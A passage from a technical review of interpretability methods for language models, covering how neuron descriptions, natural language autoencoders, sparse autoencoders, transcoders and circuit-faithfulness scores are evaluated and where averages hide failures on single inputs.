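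A description with these errors can still score highly. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and a description that reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent.

The audit is stricter than ordinary use in that it counts any activation above zero and gives rare phrases the same weight as common ones. It is closer to a worst-case test than the original score is, though it still averages over phrases.

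They then used interchange interventions to test whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest, on tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is". If the neurons described as representing locations do carry the location, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better.

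So the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. But no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, which suggests that part of the problem is describing neurons one at a time. Many researchers have since moved to sparse autoencoder features, but they still write and score descriptions in much the same way. A 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeats the warning that top examples give correlational rather than causal explanations.

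### Stable averages and unstable features

Recent scores for features look steady on average, but not for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, where 0.5 is chance. The mean correlation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. But when they drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same collection, the correlation scores of individual features showed no consistency, and the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Using such a score to pick features for closer study is therefore roughly the same as picking them at random.

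Even the average score can be misleading. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the GPT-2 feature and 3.6 in passages that didn't. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given how many the non-activating passages carried, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

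This doesn't show that the language models were counting marks, and Chen found no sign that they were. On natural passages without such cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it read the right descriptions and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. The descriptions therefore carry information, but a score of 0.84 is a poor measure of how much.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.76, but one scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The paper sensibly treats the method as validated in aggregate and each individual description as a hypothesis.

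### Putting a whole activation into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) dispense with separate units and describe an entire activation vector. Anthropic researchers introduced them in May 2026, in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs $z$. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The quality of the round trip is the fraction of variance explained,

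$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lowers the error. Unreadable code could also lower it, so the researchers first have Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the text leading up to each activation, and train both copies on these summaries. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the style of the summaries. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

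Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the text can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rest their case largely on explanations that led to findings they could confirm by other means. In one case, the defect was in an ordinary model and the researchers had not known what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's text referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, which led the team to find faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not.

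The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. While Claude was writing a couplet, the NLA's text mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations often invent details. They advise users to look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm them independently.

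### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction test does not establish whether an explanation is true. In their example, an explanation says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second part is a claim about what the activation does. If deleting that claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, a false claim in its place could score just as well. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score by moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

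Šekrst and Geld therefore want a check that could refute the description and that the verbalizer's training could not have shaped. They base it on an experiment in which a language model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal "Texas" feature with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If "Texas" had been the wrong description, the answer might not have changed in that way. For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, users should mark the claim as unverified. If it changes, they can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

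The critics admit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rhyme this way, but disagree with them about cases such as a model's belief that it is being tested. In those cases, an experiment can show that some internal state matters but not that "belief" is the right word for it. Showing that a word is the right one is hard, and one could raise a similar doubt about the "Texas" feature. The criticism of the reconstruction score is more secure, because several experiments support it.

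In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner trained two small natural language autoencoders (NLAs), one on Claude's usual summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Training also reduced the first NLA's share of plausible statements from 21 to 7.6 per cent. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, the paper reports that 64 per cent of claims about themes and 24 per cent of claims about details were accurate.

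Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2 per cent of the changes detectably affected the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction clearly depends mostly on the general subject of the text.

The explanations are still informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave explanations from four of Anthropic's released NLAs to a separate language model, which answered questions about the original passages with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Yet the passages contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the explanations' claims. Some of the unsupported claims, though not the contradicted ones, may be true of the activation, for example if they concern what the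 model expects to come next.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to fix this by adding a reward for true claims about the text. Using the reward only in a short final phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the explanations vague. They also built tests closer to what Šekrst and Geld ask for. In one, a model saw 30 multiple-choice examples with a black square next to the right option, then answered a question with the square next to a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error, then checked whether the NLA's text revealed this. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method raised it further. They suspect that a model's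 activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances.

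## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as stand-ins for the model

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to provide units that are easier to describe. It rebuilds each activation from a small number of features, which researchers read instead of the activation. A transcoder does the same for the output of one part of a layer. Both are separate networks that stand in for the model, so conclusions drawn from their features apply to the model only as far as the networks match it.

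### Superposition and the two networks

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons have several meanings because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, multiplied by their strengths. The directions have to overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as few concepts are present at once. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. When two concepts are present at strength 1, the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are, their directions sum to zero.

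An SAE tries to recover the concepts and their strengths from the activation $h$:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\phi$ sets most of the strengths to zero. It may be a ReLU, a JumpReLU (which zeroes everything below a learned threshold) or a TopK function (which keeps only the $K$ largest values). One SAE for GPT-2 represents 768-dimensional activations with 24,576 features, about 74 of which are active on a typical input.

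For an SAE, the target $y$ is the activation $h$ itself. A transcoder uses the same equations, but $h$ is the input to a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and the target is the MLP's output, so $y = \mathrm{MLP}(h)$. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's activation separately. The transcoder's task is harder than the SAE's because it has to imitate a computation rather than reproduce its input.

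In the standard version, researchers train either network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\,\big].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. Other versions penalise the number of active features or fix that number in advance.

### What the average leaves out

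The expectation is over training text, so a concept affects the objective in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose leaving out a concept adds 1 to the squared error on every token where it appears, and these errors add up. Leaving out a concept that appears on one token in 1,000 then adds 0.001 to the average error, and leaving out one that appears on one token in a million adds a thousandth of that. An SAE that left out 900 of the rare concepts would still have a lower average error than one that left out only the common concept. On the few tokens where a missing concept does appear, its whole contribution ends up in the remainder, $y - \hat{y}$, which no feature describes.

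Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about three per million. They then trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

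With these frequencies, the rarer half of the directions account for about 0.7 per cent of all appearances. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of these directions and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong units even when no direction is rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally common, three of the four SAE types still recovered almost none of them, while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. One of the three found only 3 directions out of 3,200. The fourth type, a TopK SAE, found 99.9 per cent, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on the number of active features.

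Nobody knows the right features for a real language model, but researchers can check whether an SAE's reconstructions keep information they need. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and then from an SAE's reconstructions of those activations. On test prompts similar to the training prompts, using the reconstructions lowered the probe's score by 0.0018, so someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the SAE lost almost nothing important. On prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training), the score dropped by 0.048, about 27 times as much. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this drop only to 0.039.

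To change a model's behaviour using features, researchers usually edit one feature, rebuild the activation and add the remainder back so that the rest of the model runs normally. The model can therefore still act on content that none of the features represent.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Probes built on SAE features handled distribution shift worse than an ordinary linear probe, contrary to what Smith and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that a probe restricted to a few features would rely on the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns that an ordinary probe might pick up. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones.

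SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better on average than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs did. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly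 disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

Steering tests more directly whether a feature does what its label suggests, because researchers change the model and observe the result. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their replies, using 500 concepts at each of four places across the two models. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. At both steering and detecting concepts, SAEs did worse than a much simpler method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

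These results persuaded Smith and colleagues to give SAE research a lower priority, though they still considered SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that their probing experiment was a poor test. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few human concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that they had also based the decision on other failed applications, and that a large gap between SAEs and ordinary probes was a bad sign whatever its cause. Marks's objection is reasonable for the probes with few features, but it doesn't apply to the test on reconstructions, where the probe could use everything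 the SAE had kept and still did worse on shifted data.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends SAEs more broadly. In the tasks where SAEs lost, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or add it to the output. SAEs are at a disadvantage in such tasks because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and because developers train language models to follow prompts. Peng and colleagues see more promise in tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For instance, researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. Ordinary probes can't do this without a list of candidate properties.

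This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, since a researcher can check each suggestion separately and loses little if some are wrong. It is less reassuring for an audit that must show something is absent. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the auditor will find nothing, just as if the model did not have the concept. The training objective makes this most likely for the rarest concepts.

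Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs as a tool for steering. They suspected that bad feature labels had hurt SAEs in the earlier steering test, so they made new labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. They matched each feature to a tag based on which posts activated it. On several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, though prompting still did better.

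So the labels were part of the problem, and some features do have the effects that their new labels suggest. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per forum and ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, so their result is about well-chosen features for fairly common topics. They note that the reconstruction objective probably favours such topics. Work on SAEs continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and includes a new variant that averages over turns of a conversation.

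### Comparisons with random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues gave SAEs the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations of the random and original models, and had a language model describe a sample of features and test the descriptions. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions scored about the same on the random network as on the original. Scores fell to near chance only in a control in which every appearance of a word got a new random vector.

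Random networks can produce features that are easy to describe because text already has a sparse structure. Each token is one of many thousands in the vocabulary, and a random network preserves much of the information about which one it was. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the later layers of trained models, a typical feature responded to a wider variety of tokens than in random models, where features stayed tied to one or a few. The scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. But Heap and colleagues also point out that the SAE may be faithful in both cases, since the random network does carry information about individual words.

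Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or more. The second version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent, and the descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, it matched or beat the fully trained SAE.

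That version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions start nearly at right angles to any given concept, and a turn of that size can raise their cosine with the concept from about 0 to 0.6. The version with fully fixed directions is a cleaner test. It did clearly worse, explaining only 58 per cent of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. But its single best feature for a concept was as accurate as one from a trained SAE, since some of its 73,728 features will fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders.

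Averaging scores over features can also make an SAE seem more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues give an extreme hypothetical example in which a small group of features reconstructs the activation but means nothing to a person, while every other feature responds to one specific pair of words. For GPT-2's SAE, the small group might be 768 of the 24,576 features. About 97 per cent of features would then be easy to describe, but someone reading the features active on an ordinary sentence would learn very little about what the model was doing. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active. This would expose the problem in their example, but it would also give even less weight to rare features.

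### Top features under paraphrase

All of these tests report averages. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) instead looked for the worst case among activations close to those of an ordinary sentence. It took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used the content word with the most dictionary senses in each as the target. It then rephrased each sentence at three levels. The smallest edit replaced one word before the target with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The medium edit replaced all the content words before the target. For the largest edit, a language model rewrote the sentence but kept the target. Only words before the target matter because these models process text from left to right.

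For each sentence, they recorded the target word's activation under all the paraphrases at a given level. They drew a box around these activations, from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. They then used a gradient search to look for the point in the box where the 20 strongest features overlapped least with the original 20. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. If two sets of 20 share $s$ features, it equals $s/(40-s)$.

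| Stand-in | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
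| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The table shows the overlap in each model's worst layer. For GPT-2's SAE, 0.27 corresponds to eight or nine shared features out of 20, and 0.05 to about two. For Gemma 2 2B's SAE, 0.62 corresponds to about 15, and 0.33 to about ten. Neither SAEs nor transcoders are consistently more stable. GPT-2's transcoder did much better than its SAE, but Gemma 2 2B's did worse.

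These figures are useful as limits on the worst case, because the true minimum overlap in the box can't be higher than what the search found. They don't measure the effect of swapping one word, because the search could stop anywhere in the box, and most of the box consists of activations that none of the paraphrases produced. For example, if one synonym raises only the first number in the activation and another raises only the second, the box also contains a point where both are high, although no paraphrase produced it. The target words were also chosen to be the hardest. For both reasons, the figures are weaker evidence of how often features change in normal use.

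Some of the change may also be correct, since a faithful stand-in should change when the model does. The smallest paraphrases changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. As with attributions, stability alone doesn't show that a stand-in is faithful, because one with the same features active on every input would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff had to compare the stand-in with the model directly to judge its faithfulness.

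### A certificate for a single layer

They call an SAE at layer $k$ $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}_k$ if

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k.$$

The norm is the largest error in any single entry of the activation. For a transcoder, the condition is the same, but with $\|\mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty$ on the left. A proof that either condition holds is a certificate in the strict sense.

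Ideally, one would build the set from the text. A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. For each word, one can take the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, which contains those embeddings and every point between them. Together, these hulls cover every combination of synonyms, which would otherwise take almost ten million separate checks for a ten-word sentence with five options per word. A verifier would then follow the whole set through the model to layer $k$. In practice, the set has to grow at each step to remain a safe overestimate, and it soon becomes too large to be informative. Ladner and Althoff therefore used the boxes around recorded activations as $\mathcal{H}_k$.

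To bound the error over a box, they join the two networks into a single difference network, which runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. For an SAE, one of the two branches just passes the activation on unchanged. Bounding each branch separately would be wasteful. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, their difference could be anything from −1 to 1 as far as this method can tell, even if the networks are identical. The verifier avoids this by writing each branch as a linear function of the input plus a bounded error. For instance, if the input $x$ to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output is always within 0.25 of $0.5x + 0.25$. The difference then has the form

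$$y(h) - \hat{y}(h) = (M_y - M_{\hat{y}})\,h + e, \qquad e \in [\underline{e}, \overline{e}],$$

where $M_y$ and $M_{\hat{y}}$ are the linear parts of the two branches and $e$ collects the errors. Whatever the linear parts have in common cancels out.

The verifier tries a value of $\delta$, halves it if the proof succeeds and doubles it if the proof fails, then narrows the gap between the failed and proved values. The smallest proved value is an upper bound on the worst error. A gradient search for the largest actual error in the box provides a lower bound. On layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B's SAE, with one synonym changed, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225. With full rewording they were 0.187 and 1.935, so the true worst case is much less certain for the larger boxes. Verification is feasible because an SAE has only one nonlinear layer. Checking one sentence at one layer took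 about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

GPT-2's SAE was most faithful in the early layers. At layer 1, the proved upper bound on its error was typically below 1, but paraphrasing the input changed the model's own activations by about as much. The upper bounds grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features allow meaningful interpretation. The lower bound also grew, so a loose proof does not explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, as expected, because their task is harder.

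### Retraining for a smaller bound

Training an SAE on average error does not directly limit its worst error over a whole box. Ladner and Althoff therefore retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the median proved bound by about 90 per cent, to around 50, which is still a weak guarantee for boxes that typically extend no more than about 0.7 from their centre in any direction. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound was still above 870.

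The benefit also depended on the size of the box. In a separate experiment that used the same box size for every sentence, retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 when the boxes extended 0.1 in each direction, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they extended only 0.01. Ladner and Althoff suggest that this is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since the retrained SAEs rebuild the original sentences somewhat less well. Someone who cares only about inputs very close to the tested ones could be better off with the original SAE.

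Retraining did little to keep the same features in the top 20. The verifier can prove that a feature stays there if fewer than 20 others could reach that feature's lowest possible value in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test after retraining. This is a lower bound, so more may stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself is probably the cause, since its predictions also change under small paraphrases. This is plausible, but an SAE with an error bound of 50 could still be causing some of the changes in the top 20.

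The retrained SAE had an average of 14 active features on the original sentences, down from 74. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability. Fewer features are quicker to read, but the count doesn't measure whether each one still stands for a single concept. With an average of 14 active features, the "top 20" for at least some sentences must also include inactive ones.

None of these proofs covers the whole model. The boxes come from the activations that a limited number of paraphrases produced at each layer, so another paraphrase could produce an activation outside them. Ladner and Althoff propose to fix this by checking the model block by block. If a verifier could show that every output of one block falls inside the next block's box, the separate proofs would combine into one that starts from the text. At layer 6 of GPT-2, this would require a box about five times as large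 as the ones they used, and the bounds weaken as the boxes grow.

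## Circuits that are faithful on average and wrong on single inputs

A circuit consists of the model's own components and connections, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some researchers instead trace circuits through transcoder features, which adds the transcoder's errors. To test whether a circuit carries out a task, researchers switch off everything else and check whether the model still behaves as before. They usually report one score averaged over a set of prompts, which can be high even if the circuit is wrong on many of them.

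### How researchers find a circuit

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit that they believed performs this task in GPT-2. They measured performance on each prompt by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

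To find a circuit, a researcher treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so there is an edge from every node to every later one. The researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the clue, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. To score an edge, they run the model on the original prompt but replace the edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt, then record how far the logit difference falls. Replacing the value this way is called resample ablation, while mean ablation uses the average over many prompts and zero ablation uses zeros.

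ACDC, an automated method, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the score. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates every edge's effect at once, by multiplying the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of the score. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does between a baseline and an input. With either attribution method, the researcher averages each edge's estimated effect over all the prompts, keeps the edges with the highest averages and ablates the rest.

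Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual measure of how well the remaining edges do:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The faithfulness $f$ is the share of the model's performance above the empty circuit's that the circuit recovers. Researchers generally look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target of at least 80 per cent. The share can exceed 100 per cent if the average logit difference in favour of the right answer is larger for the circuit than for the full model, and it can also be negative.

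### How errors cancel

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt and the empty circuit's is 0. A circuit that gives 6 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half is off by 2, or half of the model's performance, on every prompt. But its average is 4, so its faithfulness is 100 per cent, the same as for a circuit that gives 4 every time.

The errors cancel because the formula averages the scores before comparing them. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt instead would give an error of 50 per cent for the first circuit and zero for the second. But like any average, this measure can still hide rare failures.

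### Tests of the published circuits

In 2024 three groups examined how faithful the IOI circuit and a few others were. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this share varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit also did consistently better when the right name came second in the sentence (as Mary does in "John and Mary") than when it came first, a difference that an average over both can hide.

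The 87 per cent figure also depended on the procedure. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they ablated individual edges in the IOI circuit instead of whole components, the score rose, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100 per cent. The score fell when they replaced mean ablation with resample ablation, and also when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only those the circuit specifies.

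Some of these differences come from the ablation method, not from a mistake about the mechanism. Zero ablation removes everything an edge carries, including information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Resample and mean ablation preserve that information. A circuit tested with zero ablation therefore has to supply it, while a circuit tested with the other two only has to select the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation. But the choice of ablation doesn't explain the differences between prompts, which remained when they kept the procedure fixed.

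*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three criteria for an ideal circuit into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The independence test checks whether the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, has lost all the information relevant to the task. The minimality test checks whether every edge in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant edge added at random. Two circuits that programmers had built into toy models passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and so did the circuit for the greater-than task, which is to choose a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

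Despite these failures, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and 50 per cent of the greater-than circuit's with little loss. The equivalence test doesn't measure the size of errors. The circuit that recovers 150 per cent on half the prompts and 50 per cent on the rest would pass, because it outscores the model on exactly half the prompts. A circuit that recovers 99 per cent on every prompt would fail, because it never outscores the model.

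To look at single inputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's predictions with the model's on a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts for each of three tasks. Despite the title, they drew the pairs at random and did not search for ones that would break the circuit. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities,

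$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p_{\text{model}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}(t)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the predictions match and can't be negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. If the model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55 per cent, and a divergence of 8.83 means about one in 6,800.

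| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation (docstring) | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit's worst error is about the same as the IOI circuit's average error, although both circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. One of the IOI circuit's worst errors was on a prompt in which Alicia and Steven had fun at a hospital and Steven gave a kiss to someone. The model's top answer was Alicia and the circuit's was Steven, by a wide margin. Eight of the ten worst prompts involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is at best part of the explanation, because the other two prompts involved a basketball.

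Each of these errors depends on a pair of prompts, so the original prompt isn't always the cause. In three of the ten worst IOI cases, the corrupted prompt happened to contain the wrong name that the circuit gave. The choice of pairs also affects the average. In the table, both prompts in an IOI pair have the same place and object. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let these differ, the mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. In the published account of the circuit, the place and object play no role in choosing the name, so changing them should have made little difference. The increase is better evidence that the circuit is missing something than any single bad pair.

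They also calculated that, with 1,049 independent samples, the sixth-largest error has a 95 per cent probability of being at least as large as the true 99th percentile. This bounds the error on all but the worst 1 per cent of inputs. Bounding it on those too requires a circuit with proved properties.

### When the formula exaggerates an error

Scores of tens of thousands of per cent may come from the formula rather than from catastrophic failures. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, first tested another explanation. Discovery methods average each edge's score over many prompts, so the resulting circuit might be a compromise that fits some prompts badly. They therefore found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. The task was subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where a text such as "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb.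 Most of these circuits fitted their own prompt well, but for one prompt the unfaithfulness, defined as $|1 - f|$, was as high as 20, an error of 2,000 per cent. Averaging over prompts therefore wasn't the main cause.

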